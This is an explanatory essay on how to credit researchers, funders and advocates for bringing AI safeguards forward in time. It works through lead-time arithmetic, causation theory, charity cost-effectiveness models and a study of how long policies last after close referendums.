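# Crediting actors for making AI safeguards arrive earlier

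## What it means to credit an actor with time gained

An AI safeguard is a technique, practice or rule for making AI systems safer or easier to check. The actor who introduces one may be a researcher, a company, a charity or a government office. People who fund this work or choose a career in it have to decide how much of a safeguard's benefit to credit to that actor. They can credit the actor with all the good the safeguard ever does, or only with the time gained, meaning how much sooner the safeguard arrived than it otherwise would have. The two methods can easily give results that differ by a factor of ten, and the choice between them depends mostly on what would have happened without the actor.

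Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a raw language model into a chatbot or other assistant. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Without the people who developed RLHF, assistants trained this way might never have existed, or they might have arrived some months later. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that if others would have done RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work on it must have been neutral. Someone replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and claimed that making things happen sooner is the main kind of effect that anything has in most of science and engineering.

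The critic overlooks the case in which someone else would have done the work, but later. In that case, the fact that someone else would have done it is not a reason to give the actor no credit at all.

### Lead time and the two kinds of credit

Arrival is the date on which a safeguard reaches a named stage, such as first use in a product. Call the actual date T1. Counterfactual arrival, T0, is the date on which the safeguard would have reached the same stage had the actor not done its work. Lead time is the gap between them:

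L = T0 − T1

The 0 in T0 stands for the world without the actor, which is why T0 is the later date. Nobody observes T0, so every lead time is an estimate.

```
              T1                 T0
--------------|------------------|-----------------------> time
              |<-- lead time --->|
              |   acceleration   |
              |     credit       |
              |
              |<-- existence credit: everything after T1 -->
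```

Existence credit covers the safeguard's whole benefit from T1 onwards, on the grounds that the safeguard would not have existed without the actor. Acceleration credit covers only the benefit between T1 and T0, because the world would have had the safeguard after T0 anyway. If the safeguard would never have arrived without the actor, the two credits are equal.

Now put numbers on it. A safeguard prevents 100 harms a month, and it came six months early. Over its first five years the account looks like this:

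| Period | Harms prevented with the actor | Harms prevented without the actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 to T0 (6 months) | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| T0 to the end of year five (54 months) | 5,400 | 5,400 | 0 |
| Whole five years | 6,000 | 5,400 | 600 |

Existence credit is 6,000 harms prevented, and acceleration credit is 600. Extending the table to ten years doubles existence credit to 12,000 but leaves acceleration credit at 600.

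The gain does not depend on how long the safeguard is used, and this result is quite general. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord derives it for the whole of human history. He draws value over time as a curve and measures the value of a change to history as the area between the old curve and the new one. Shifting the curve earlier by a short time δt, with the end date fixed, adds roughly (value per year at the end − value per year now) × δt. The formula does not include how long the future lasts. For a single safeguard, it gives (100 − 0) × 6 = 600. A slow start doesn't change the total either. If the safeguard takes a year to spread, every level of use still comes six months sooner, so the gain is still 600, though some of it now falls after T0.

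The figure of 600 assumes that whatever finally makes the safeguard obsolete would do so on the same day no matter when the safeguard was introduced. Suppose instead that developers retire the safeguard exactly five years after introducing it and replace it with nothing. Then it prevents 6,000 harms in both worlds, only on different dates, and the actor's net gain is zero.

Crediting an actor with time gained also assumes that the later version would have been just as good. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case where the later version would have been better. A bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and revives the patient with CPR, but damages the patient's spine, which the paramedics would not have done. The bystander gains a few seconds, but the patient would have been better off if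 the paramedics had treated them.

Crediting an actor with time gained also assumes that the safeguard provides benefits continuously, so that having it earlier adds to the total. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt observes that a solved problem usually provides benefits whenever anyone uses the answer, and that without a given piece of work the answer generally comes later. His exception is a cipher that someone wants to break in order to read a single message. Similarly, if a safeguard matters for only one event, having it six months early provides its full benefit if the event happens during those six months and no benefit otherwise.

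Charities outside AI already count this way. In late 2020 LEEP, which works against lead paint, tested paint in Malawi and took the results to the country's Bureau of Standards, which committed to begin implementing regulations. To value the work, LEEP (2021) compared children's exposure with a scenario in which regulation came after nine years, though it said it was not sure how long regulation would have taken. According to *Sign of quality of life in GiveWell's analyses*, the charity evaluator GiveWell also used nine years when it recommended a grant of about $7 million to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention. GiveWell assumed that the Centre gets pesticides commonly used in suicide withdrawn that much earlier in each country where it operates, and the expected result was 25,938 lives saved. That total is less precise than it looks, because it rises and falls with the assumed nine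 years.

### Doing it and making the difference

Much of the disagreement over credit comes from confusing the claim that an actor did something with the claim that it would not have happened without them. Philosophers of causation have studied the difference for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) starts from David Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference to what would have happened without it, then gives an example that challenges this idea. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it slightly later if she had not thrown.

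A dated paper or product launch can show that an actor was the first to produce a safeguard. Existence credit also requires that nobody else was already developing it or would have done so later, and evidence about the actor's own work cannot settle that.

Lewis's later theory, from 2000, bases causation on whether, when and how one event depends on another, so it covers effects on timing. But critics complained that it counts too many things as causes. Jonathan Bennett's example is rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February. He holds that, according to common sense, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. By the same reasoning, an actor who speeds up a safeguard that was already on its way causes it to arrive earlier but doesn't cause the safeguard itself.

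*Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, an online post about scientific progress, illustrates the distinction with the discovery of oxygen. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered it in 1772, and Joseph Priestley did so independently in 1774. The discovery's impact was huge, but Scheele's lead time was about two years at most. One reader replied that an idea's total impact is usually more relevant, and that we learn little from the counterfactual measure except to work in neglected areas. That seems right for a historian asking which ideas shaped the world. Total impact is less useful to a funder choosing between two actors for one grant, because the funder needs to know what each grant would change.

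### What to remove

T0 is undefined until someone specifies what is missing from the world without the actor. Lewis said to imagine the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history". That is easy for a thrown rock, but a research paper can be removed in several ways. If only the paper is removed, its authors still have the idea and will probably write it up again within weeks. If the lead author is removed, a colleague may need several months to get there. If the whole organisation is removed, T0 becomes the time when some other organisation would have got there. Suppose the three lead times are one month, five months and two years (the numbers are invented). At 100 harms a month, the credit is 100, 500 or 2,400 harms, even though what actually happened is the same in each case.

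All three figures are valid, but for different purposes. The one-month figure matters for deciding whether to publish, the five-month figure for deciding whether to hire, and the two-year figure for a donor who paid to set up the organisation. It is a mistake to quote the organisation's lead time as the paper's.

Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, think every causal claim should state the alternative to which the cause is being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example involving Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake rather than leaving the shop empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it made no difference. Similarly, a company's decision to publish its safety tests can be compared with publishing nothing, publishing a year later or handing the job to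 someone else, and each comparison has its own T0.

The lead time also depends on when the counterfactual departs from actual history. The usual rule is to hold the past fixed until just before the thing that changes. If an organisation drops its safeguard project the week before it starts, its staff stay and work on something else. If nobody ever founds the organisation, the same people spend those years at other laboratories, where some may well work on the same safeguard. Removing the whole organisation can therefore give a shorter lead time than removing only the project.

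Actors' lead times also can't simply be added together. Suppose A introduces a safeguard in January, B would have introduced it that July, and C two years after A. A's lead time is six months, because without A the safeguard would have come in July. B's is zero, because A was first. But without either of them, the safeguard would have come two years later, so their combined lead time is two years. A funder who supported both can fairly claim the two years, but neither grantee can.

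Comparing a person with whoever would have taken the job instead is misleadingly simple, according to 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which says the organisation's early advice sometimes did this. One reason is that the person who would have taken the job can do other work. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's notes on the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a mathematical question. When someone solves it, the answer comes somewhat earlier, and somebody who would have found it later does something else. Acceleration credit leaves out the benefit of that freed effort. Cotton-Barratt assigns it a value in his model and thinks it will rarely change the result by more than a factor of two.

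His model also shows how small a removal can be. If a field is spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, one extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years. For nuclear fusion he supposes spending of $5 billion a year, so an extra dollar brings fusion forward by about six thousandths of a second. He also supposes that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, which makes that time worth $200 if success is certain. Allowing for a 50% chance of success by the time the field has spent a hundred times as much as it has today, he gets about $22 of benefit per dollar. His inputs are rough guesses, but tiny lead times can clearly be worth paying for.

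### Which arrival to date

A safeguard arrives in stages. Someone has the idea, someone builds a working demonstration, a company uses it in a product, the industry comes to expect it, and in some cases a law requires it. An actor can be years ahead at one stage and level with everyone else at the next.

Gregor Mendel, the standard case from science, worked out laws of inheritance that his contemporaries neglected and several other scientists rediscovered decades later. According to a comment under *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, Mendel got the priority but does not seem to have made much counterfactual difference. He had the idea decades early, but it came into use almost no sooner than it would have without him. If a company adopts a well-known technique a year before its rivals would have, the product arrives a year earlier, though the idea does not.

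Reaching an early stage sooner brings a later stage forward only if the early stage was holding it up. If a demonstration comes a year early but no product can use it until computers become cheaper, the product arrives no sooner than it would have anyway. So an estimate should measure the time gained at the stage where the benefit begins, which for most safeguards is when they are used, become an industry norm or become a legal duty. LEEP sensibly applied its nine-year estimate to the regulation, because a paint study alone doesn't protect children from lead.

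RLHF changes the model directly, so any benefit reaches the public when a developer releases a product trained with it, whereas other safeguards work through people.

A model card is a short public document stating a model's intended uses, test results and limits. It helps readers decide whether the model suits their purpose, but doesn't change the model itself. A single card helps only the users of that model. Buyers and regulators can compare models only when many developers publish cards, so most of the benefit arrives when publishing them becomes the industry norm.

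In third-party evaluation, an organization outside the developer tests an AI system or the developer's claims about safety. The tester might be a private firm, a non-profit or a government institute, and it often needs access that only the developer can grant. Outside testing is valuable because a company has an interest in how its own tests come out. An outsider can test a model before release, while the developer can still fix or withhold it, or long afterward. These two kinds of testing can arrive at different times, so an actor who brought post-release testing forward by a year may have done nothing to bring pre-release testing forward.

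## The case that safeguards would have come anyway and credit is measured in time

Paul Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to justify his work on RLHF at OpenAI. He said in the comments that RLHF was going to happen "sooner or later", but he claims that his team did it before it mattered commercially, which let researchers start on the next problem earlier. He also thinks the team steered the field towards a cleaner method than the makeshift ones it might have settled for.

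His argument applies to much more than RLHF. He says that as AI systems improve, RLHF becomes more important, but it also becomes more certain that somebody would have done it. The commercial value that makes a technique matter also attracts other people to it. So safeguards with large benefits tend to have a high chance of independent arrival, meaning that the same safeguard, or a working substitute, would have appeared later without drawing on the first. This is awkward for existence credit, because actors could claim the most credit for the safeguards that other people had the best reasons to build.

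The argument is strongest when the people who would build the safeguard also profit from it. A company whose chatbot ignores its customers' instructions loses business, so it will look for a fix even if no one has published one. Companies have less reason to independently develop a practice that protects the public but costs them money.

Substitutes strengthen Christiano's case. He thinks that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that some cruder alternative worked just as well, rather than that nobody tried. The public would then lose RLHF's advantages over the alternative and the benefit of having it sooner. Both losses are usually much smaller than the total benefit of well-behaved assistants.

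Christiano also disagreed with another commenter, who had credited ChatGPT's success mostly to RLHF and treated it as worth billions of dollars of extra investment in AI. He replied that one could say similar things about decisions by Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, the network design behind modern language models. He argued that such claims would add up to far more than the variation in investment they are supposed to explain. He thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long.

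The adding-up objection is weaker than it looks, as Christiano himself pointed out later in the exchange. When factors are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent factors can each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many actors can therefore each have a large effect, and nobody can dismiss a claim just because others could make similar ones. The point about time still holds. If the money would have come later anyway, the size of the actor's effect depends on how much sooner it came.

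This reflects a broader disagreement about history. Christiano says he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while the other commenter tends to see events as more contingent and random, and that they differ in the same way about other technologies. Someone who shares Christiano's view will expect short lead times in almost every case, even before checking the dates.

Credit measured in time can still be substantial. As the reply to the critic of RLHF research pointed out, other people would also have scaled up language models, yet hardly anyone thinks that scaling them up early made no difference. Harm has to be measured the same way. If safety research also makes AI more profitable and so speeds up dangerous capabilities, the harm is how much sooner those capabilities arrive. It would be unfair to blame RLHF's developers for the whole chatbot boom while crediting them only with making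 chatbots safer a few months sooner.

Developing a safeguard early can also make little difference. According to Christiano, the most compelling argument against his work's impact is that most of the follow-up methods needed larger models than anyone had at the time, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

### Why speeding something up counts as causing it

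People who say that a researcher "gave us" a safeguard rarely mean that we would never have had it otherwise. Philosophers have worked out why people so naturally talk this way, which helps explain how people claim credit for a safeguard's existence when credit is due only for making it arrive earlier.

In Bennett's *Event-causation* (1987), April rain delays a forest fire, so lightning starts it in June instead of May. Bennett holds that we judge hastening an event differently from delaying it, which suggests that an actor who speeds up a safeguard does more than change a date, as the rain did. If lightning sets fire to a forest in May, we say that it caused the fire without asking whether the forest would have burned later.

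He tests this with a stone that falls from a wall. You learn that a movement of his affected when the stone fell, and you have to guess whether informed observers would say the movement caused the fall. That information alone gives you no basis for a guess. You will guess yes if he adds that the stone would otherwise have fallen later, and no if he adds that it would have fallen earlier.

Bennett concludes that to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". On this account, an actor caused a safeguard if it would otherwise have come a month later, and also if nobody else would ever have produced it. So showing that an actor caused a safeguard doesn't show that she deserves all the credit for it.

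Deaths show this especially clearly, since everyone dies eventually and any cause of death only makes it happen sooner. If a gunman shoots an 80-year-old man dead, a court can rightly say the gunman killed him, and a health economist can rightly measure the loss as the years he had left, perhaps eight or nine. Charities that speak of lives saved are also counting time gained.

Bennett mainly wanted to attack the theory that a cause is whatever the effect would not have happened without. Suppose he kicks a pebble off a wall a few seconds before a wrecker's ball would have knocked it off. His kick caused the fall, so the theory implies that the later fall would have been a different event. Now suppose you push him so that he misses, and the ball knocks the pebble off. Your push only delayed the fall and did not cause it, so the theory implies that the earlier fall would have been the same event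 as the later one. The theory therefore makes the two falls both the same event and different events.

Crediting an actor for a safeguard's existence requires deciding whether the same safeguard would have existed without them. If a rival would have built a version two years later under another name, there may be no right answer as to whether it would have been the same safeguard. Measuring lead time avoids this question because it requires only a description of what the safeguard has to do and the date on which something first did it.

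Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, came to a similar conclusion about events in general. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December and regarded it as the same talk. But if Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw, had not been hanged, we would call his eventual death a different one. Lewis thought that we have never decided how much delay turns one event into another. His theory avoids the question by treating causation as one event's influence on whether, when and how another happens.

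On this theory, causation comes in degrees. An actor whose absence would have delayed a safeguard by two years influenced it more, other things being equal, than one whose absence would have delayed it by a week. Almost everything has some influence. Even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters how a thrown rock breaks a bottle. Lewis says we may ignore such tiny differences in ordinary talk, but funders can't always do so, as the fusion example showed.

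Lewis also counts delayers as causes. He holds that the doctors who treated Kelly's wounds so that he would live to be hanged were joint causes of the death he died. Lewis draws on the philosopher Penelope Mackie to explain why we hesitate over such cases. A delayer often makes way for a later version of an event by preventing an earlier one. When asked whether the delayer prevented the event or caused it, we choose "prevented" and overlook that it might have done both. We don't face that choice with hastening, because a hastener never holds the event back.

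Under a more recent proposal, we call something a cause only if the effect would have been easier to prevent without it, meaning that a smaller change in circumstances would have been enough. The May lightning qualifies because, once it strikes, the forest would be spared only if both the May and June lightning were removed, whereas without the May strike, removing the June lightning would be enough. The April rain does the opposite, since it takes away one of the fire's two chances, so we say that the forest burned in spite of the rain.

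This account also explains why some things that speed up an event don't cause it. Suzy plans to visit Greece in October, but a change to the teaching timetable makes that impossible, so she goes in September. The change brought her trip forward, but she went in spite of it. Similarly, an AI company might publish its safety tests in spring because it has cancelled the autumn budget for publishing them. The tests come out sooner, but whoever cancelled the budget deserves no credit for that.

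An actor who brings a safeguard forward usually also makes it more likely to arrive at all, which a single figure for lead time can miss. Suppose again that a safeguard prevents 100 harms a month, with a 90% chance that a rival would have introduced it six months later and a 10% chance that nobody else would have done so within five years. Over those five years, the expected credit is 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 6,000 = 1,140 harms, nearly twice the 600 for a six-month lead. This method still measures credit in time, but averages over the possible arrival dates.

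Lewis gives one reason to distrust estimates of how much earlier an actor made safeguards arrive. He says historians trace chains of causes and do not ask what would have happened otherwise, because over long intervals the answers become too speculative to tell us much. That is a good reason to trust an estimate of several months more than one of several decades.

### How funders put a number on the time gained

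Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker whose causes include the risks of advanced AI, applies this view when it assesses research grants. According to its *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025), staff assume that a grant lets researchers develop a technology sooner, usually by two to seven years, and never creates one that would otherwise not have existed. The staff call the exact number "highly debatable", and the rule itself is a starting assumption, not a finding from past grants.

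One of their examples concerns atorvastatin, a cheap and widely used cholesterol drug. An early trial suggested that adding it to the standard treatment helps tuberculosis patients, and the grant would pay $320,000 for the next trial.

| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Patients in treatment when the final trial reports, eight years after the grant | 5.5 million |
| Patients who would add the drug (60%) | 3.3 million |
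| Deaths prevented a year (mortality falls from 6% to 5.4%) | about 19,900 |
| Healthy life-years gained a year (27 for each death prevented) | about 539,500 |
| Value a year, at $100,000 for each healthy life-year | $54 billion |
| Time gained | 1 year |
| Chance that the trials succeed | 40% |
| Cost of all the remaining research and rollout | $7 million |

The return is therefore $54 billion a year × 1 year × 40% ÷ $7 million, or about 3,000. Each dollar does as much good as giving $3,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. Open Philanthropy looks for a return of slightly over 2,000.

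Existence credit would make this calculation useless for choosing between grants. If the staff credited the grant with twenty years of use at the same rate, the return would be about 60,000, and a trial one-twentieth as promising would still meet the funding threshold. Limiting the credit to the time gained lets the calculation rule out some grants.

More than a year after making the grant, the staff said they would now change three of the inputs. They would lower the chance of success from 40% to 30%. They would raise the time gained from one year to three, because the researcher had few other sources of money and they had supported him before he published his most promising results. They would also allow 18 years instead of eight for the drug to come into wide use, and fewer people will have tuberculosis by then.

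The staff say only that the return would go up, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They had assumed new cases fall by 2% a year, so after ten more years there would be about 82% as many patients. That gives a return of $54 billion × 0.82 × 3 years × 30% ÷ $7 million, or about 5,700. With the new inputs but the old speed-up of one year, the return would be about 1,900, just below the bar. So the decision to fund the trial now depends on the number of years gained, the input with the least evidence.

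The two reasons for choosing three years are useful beyond medicine. An actor probably gains more time by backing work that few others will fund, and by backing it before the results are good enough to attract other funders. An investigator can check both conditions.

Many AI safeguards are practices that companies have to agree to adopt, so reforms in how food companies treat chickens are a closer parallel to most safeguards than drugs are. Open Philanthropy funds groups that press for these reforms, and it also considers how many years sooner the reforms came. When a group wins a new pledge, the staff usually apply an adjustment of 40–60% for the work still needed to make the company keep it. An AI company's promise to open its models to outside testers deserves a similar adjustment, because the testing may start years after the promise.

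### What eight years bought in Malawi

Malawi already had mandatory limits on lead in paint when LEEP took its paint results to the country's Bureau of Standards. The Bureau had never implemented them, reportedly because nobody knew that local paint contained lead. LEEP therefore brought forward the enforcement of an existing rule. In its model, enforcement starts after one year with LEEP's work and after nine years without it, so the work brings enforcement forward by eight years.

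LEEP had some reason to think the wait would have been long. It knew of nobody else working on the problem in Malawi, and officials had indicated they would not act without evidence. But these facts don't show how long the wait would have been, and LEEP says of the eight years, "This is a guess." The guess could easily be too low, because a neglected rule, unlike a promising drug, may have nobody else working on it, and policies that fail to pass once often don't pass later.

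LEEP estimates that its programme costs $14 per healthy life-year if it gains eight years, $21 if it gains four, and $12 if it gains twelve. It counts income gains in the same unit. If the benefit were proportional to the time gained and the total cost were fixed, the cost per healthy life-year would be $28 for four years and about $9 for twelve.

The total cost rises with the number of years by which enforcement comes early. LEEP expects to spend $80,000 a year for five years however much time it gains. The government spends $75,000 a year on enforcement, but LEEP counts this only for the years gained, because the government would have had to pay for the later years anyway. LEEP then halves the government's share, on the grounds that the government would otherwise have spent the money on something less cost-effective.

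| Years gained | LEEP's spending | Government spending, halved | Total | Cost per healthy life-year | Implied healthy life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $400,000 | $150,000 | $550,000 | $21 | 26,000 |
| 8 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $14 | 50,000 |
| 12 | $400,000 | $450,000 | $850,000 | $12 | 71,000 |

The last column is the total divided by the cost per healthy life-year. It is only a rough guide because it ignores LEEP's discounting of future costs. By this estimate, the benefit stays nearly proportional to the time gained, at about 6,500 healthy life-years per year gained in the first row and 5,900 in the last. Most of the departure from proportion comes from the government's costs, which grow with every year gained.

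The benefit per year gained probably falls a little as the lead time grows. LEEP discounts future benefits at 4% a year, so a benefit in year 20 counts for less than half as much as one now. It also stops counting benefits 20 years after enforcement begins, although lead paint stays on walls for much longer. Compliance takes 15 years to reach 100%, so with a longer lead time, more of the gain comes after that cutoff.

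A bad guess about lead time therefore matters less to a funder than it seems to. If LEEP gained only one year, the same rough figures give about $67 per healthy life-year. LEEP has elsewhere calculated a cost of $746 per healthy life-year for giving cash directly to people in poverty, though it warns that the two programmes are hard to compare. The Malawi estimate depends more on how much of the country's lead exposure comes from paint. LEEP assumes 20%, but if the true share is 5%, the cost rises from $14 to $48, a bigger increase than halving the lead time would cause.

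LEEP has since replaced the Malawi analysis with a 2024 model of 13 countries, which estimates an average cost of $4.49 and counts benefits until 2100. Enforcement had not begun in most of those countries when LEEP built the model, so the figures are mainly predictions.

### Sharing credit as well as counting years

In Malawi, the regulator had to act on LEEP's evidence and the manufacturers had to change their paint. If enforcement needed LEEP, the regulator and the manufacturers to work, each could claim the full eight years, and their claims would total three times the benefit. Open Philanthropy tried to deal with this problem in its estimate for a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. The grant would pay a non-profit to validate the scanner and help a government start using it.

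The staff first estimated the benefit of scanning for one year. They assumed that paint accounts for 5% of the lead burden in poorer countries and that countries with 20% of the burden would adopt the scanner, so scanning would apply to 1% of the burden. They assumed it would remove 32% of that, and gave the method a 50% chance of becoming an official reference method. The expected benefit is therefore 0.16% of the total burden, which they value at about $2.3 trillion a year, or roughly $3.65 billion.

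They then multiplied by eight for the years gained, by 10% for the scanner's share of the credit and by 80% for Open Philanthropy's share of the scanner's development. This gives $2.3 billion, a return of about 6,500 times the project's cost of roughly $350,000. They describe the eight years and the 10% as "important but speculative".

Multiplying a speed-up by a credit share discounts for the work of two different groups. The eight years allow for whoever would have developed the method later, while the 10% share leaves the rest of the credit to the regulators who use the scanner and the advocates who push for its adoption. If those regulators and advocates were ready to act and lacked only a cheap test, they would have achieved nothing with the scanner for eight years without the grant. A strict counterfactual test would then credit the grant with the whole benefit of those years, so the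 10% can't be a further correction for what would have happened anyway.

The 10% makes more sense as a way to account for what regulators and advocates spend. In the tuberculosis example, the staff included everyone's costs and counted the whole benefit. They noted that a funder who pays about 4.5% of the costs should take about 4.5% of the credit. By that rule, a 10% share for the scanner implies that regulators and advocates spend nine times as much as the developers, or about $3.2 million. At the $75,000 a year that LEEP assumed for Malawi, this would pay for eight years of enforcement in about five countries. Malawi has only four local paint manufacturers to monitor, so enforcement would probably cost more in bigger countries, and 10% may give the scanner too much credit.

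With the tuberculosis method, an investigator would not have to choose a credit share, which nobody can look up. The full benefit of eight years is about $29 billion, so the project would reach a return of 2,000 if everyone involved spent less than about $14.6 million combined. An investigator can research their total spending by asking regulators what enforcement costs.

The guess of eight years could still involve double discounting. If the staff chose eight rather than twelve because advocates were already pushing for better tests, they discounted for the advocates twice, once in the speed-up and again in the 10%. They don't explain how they chose eight, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

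The 80% is more clearly a problem. The staff use it to reduce the benefit to account for other funders of the scanner's development, but then divide by what they call the total cost of the project. If that total includes the other funders' money, the estimate counts them against the grant twice. Removing the 80%, or dividing by only Open Philanthropy's share of the cost, raises the return from about 6,500 to about 8,300.

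## The case that some safeguards would never have come, or would have come in another form

Open Philanthropy assumes that research grants only speed up technologies that would have arrived anyway. That is reasonable for a promising drug but less so for a law, because legislators can ignore a good idea for decades. Someone who gets such a law passed may deserve almost as much credit as if it would never have passed without them, and the evidence for this is better than for most claims about what would have happened otherwise.

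In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 policies that US states had voted on in close referendums since 1900. He wanted to know whether passing a policy still affects the law decades later, or whether the losing side tends to get its way eventually.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Freitas-Groff used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%. Comparing all winners with all losers would not isolate the effect of passing, because a policy that wins 70% of the vote is popular and might well have become law by some other route. A policy with 50.5% of the vote and one with 49.5% have about the same support, and rain on polling day could have swapped their results. On average, narrow winners and narrow losers should differ only in whether they became law, so a difference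 in their later history is an effect of passing. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The method fails if campaigners can turn a narrow loss into a narrow win, or if places where measures narrowly pass differ from those where they narrowly fail. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, checked for both problems in a separate set of 1,640 local votes on preserving open land. They found no sign of manipulation around the threshold, and the towns on either side were similar. Their results differed from those of a more conventional comparison by a factor of about ten.

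In Freitas-Groff's data, many of the narrow losers became law in the first years or decades after the vote, but then they largely stopped catching up with the narrow winners. After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, against just under 40% of the narrow losers. So about half of the winners still in force would probably not have been law by then if they had lost the vote, even with a century for someone else to get them passed.

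The 40-point gap probably understates what a campaign achieves, because the study compares winning a vote with losing one, and supporters of a defeated policy often try again. Gill and colleagues estimate that nearly half of towns try again within five years of a narrow defeat, and that over a quarter go on to pass a measure. A funder who paid for the only campaign anyone would ever have run should compare it with no campaign at all. Freitas-Groff puts the difference at around 60 points, but has to assume that passing a policy on a later attempt has the same lasting effect as passing it on the first.

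He thinks the gap lasts because people lose interest. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Afterward, interest falls back to normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever way the vote went. He found no evidence that people change their minds in response to a policy, or that passing a policy creates support for it. The policies he judged important persisted about as well as the rest.

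Credit is hard to measure by how much earlier a safeguard arrived if it might never have come otherwise. According to Freitas-Groff, organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, typically treat a new policy as arriving about five years early. One analysis he cites assumed four years for every ballot initiative, and another assumed 18 months for regulation of US coal plants. He argues that such figures are more than ten times too low, and that passing a policy probably adds at least 100 years to its expected time in force.

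The figure of 100 years goes beyond Freitas-Groff's data. The gap is 100 percentage points just after the vote and later settles at around 40, which gives perhaps 40 to 50 extra years in the first century. Even that is eight to ten times the usual assumption of five years, but the claim of more than ten times depends on the gap lasting well into a second century. Freitas-Groff has some reason to expect this, because the gap was closing much more slowly in the later years.

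### Laws that stay in force and stop mattering

A law can remain on the books after it stops doing any good. In the comments on Freitas-Groff's post, Vasco Grilo suggested that analysts who write "five years" may choose a short period because they expect the benefits to fade, not because they think the policy would otherwise have passed five years later.

How much this matters depends on how fast the benefits fade. If they shrink by 10% a year (an invented rate), even a permanent policy is worth only ten years of its initial benefit, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A 40-point gap is then worth four of those years, plus a little for the larger gap at the start, so the assumption of five years would have been about right.

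Freitas-Groff agreed that the length of the period and the yearly benefit are linked. He was open to using 50 to 100 years instead of the roughly 150 that his results seem to suggest, but still thought five to ten was too low by a factor of ten. Grilo's objection seems stronger in a field that changes quickly. The study records whether some version of a policy is in force, which doesn't show whether its benefits fade by 1% or 10% a year. Grilo proposed also looking at outcomes, such as the number of caged hens.

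A different policy can also achieve much of what a defeated one would have. If voters reject an animal welfare measure and legislators later shrink the farming sector, the study counts the measure as lost, though the animals may be about as well off as if it had passed. Freitas-Groff thinks such substitutes make little difference overall, because they should be more common in some policy areas than others, but the gap hardly varies by topic. He is less sure about policies that legislators can make stronger or weaker. Failed tax proposals and failed bills in the US Congress seem more likely to pass later in a weaker form. In the votes on open land, too, towns where the measure first failed never caught up in funding, on average, with towns where it passed.

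The lasting effect was also smaller for prominent issues, those that got more news coverage before the election or directly affected more people. Freitas-Groff says the difference isn't dramatic, but his explanation predicts it, since people go back to questions they still care about.

### Whether AI safeguards behave like ballot measures

AI gets a lot of attention, but interest in its safety has come and gone. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws and commitments up to June 2026, describes safety as a leading concern for governments in 2023 that faded afterwards. The international AI summits and the British and American government institutes for AI safety dropped "safety" from their names. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House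 considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

Attention did move on, as Freitas-Groff's explanation requires, but it returned within about three years, so supporters of a safeguard that failed in 2023 did not have to wait decades for another chance.

California's experience gives some support to both views of credit. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Both texts require developers to write and publish a plan for managing severe risks, so the veto delayed that requirement by about a year. SB 1047 also had a "kill switch" provision on shutting a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes one, so the veto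 has so far kept that safeguard out of the law. A single lead time for "AI regulation in California" would not accurately describe the veto's effect on either safeguard.

The referendum study is a poorer guide to voluntary company practices than to laws. When attention fades, a law stays in force because nobody bothers to repeal it, but a company practice such as safety testing can lapse because staff have to repeat it with every new model. Freitas-Groff guesses that company policies don't last as long as laws. Training techniques differ even more from ballot measures, because developers can replace a method within months and their rivals have commercial reasons to find a good one. The study therefore supports a sizeable chance that some legal duties would never have come, especially obscure ones that nobody would have revisited, but it is hardly evidence about a technique such as RLHF.

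### How an early version shapes what follows

Even if a safeguard was certain to come, its first version may set the pattern for later ones. An AI law has to define which models it covers. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The order is now defunct, but according to CSIS it inspired the thresholds in later US bills. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, and most of its duties apply only to developers that also have over $500 million in annual revenue.

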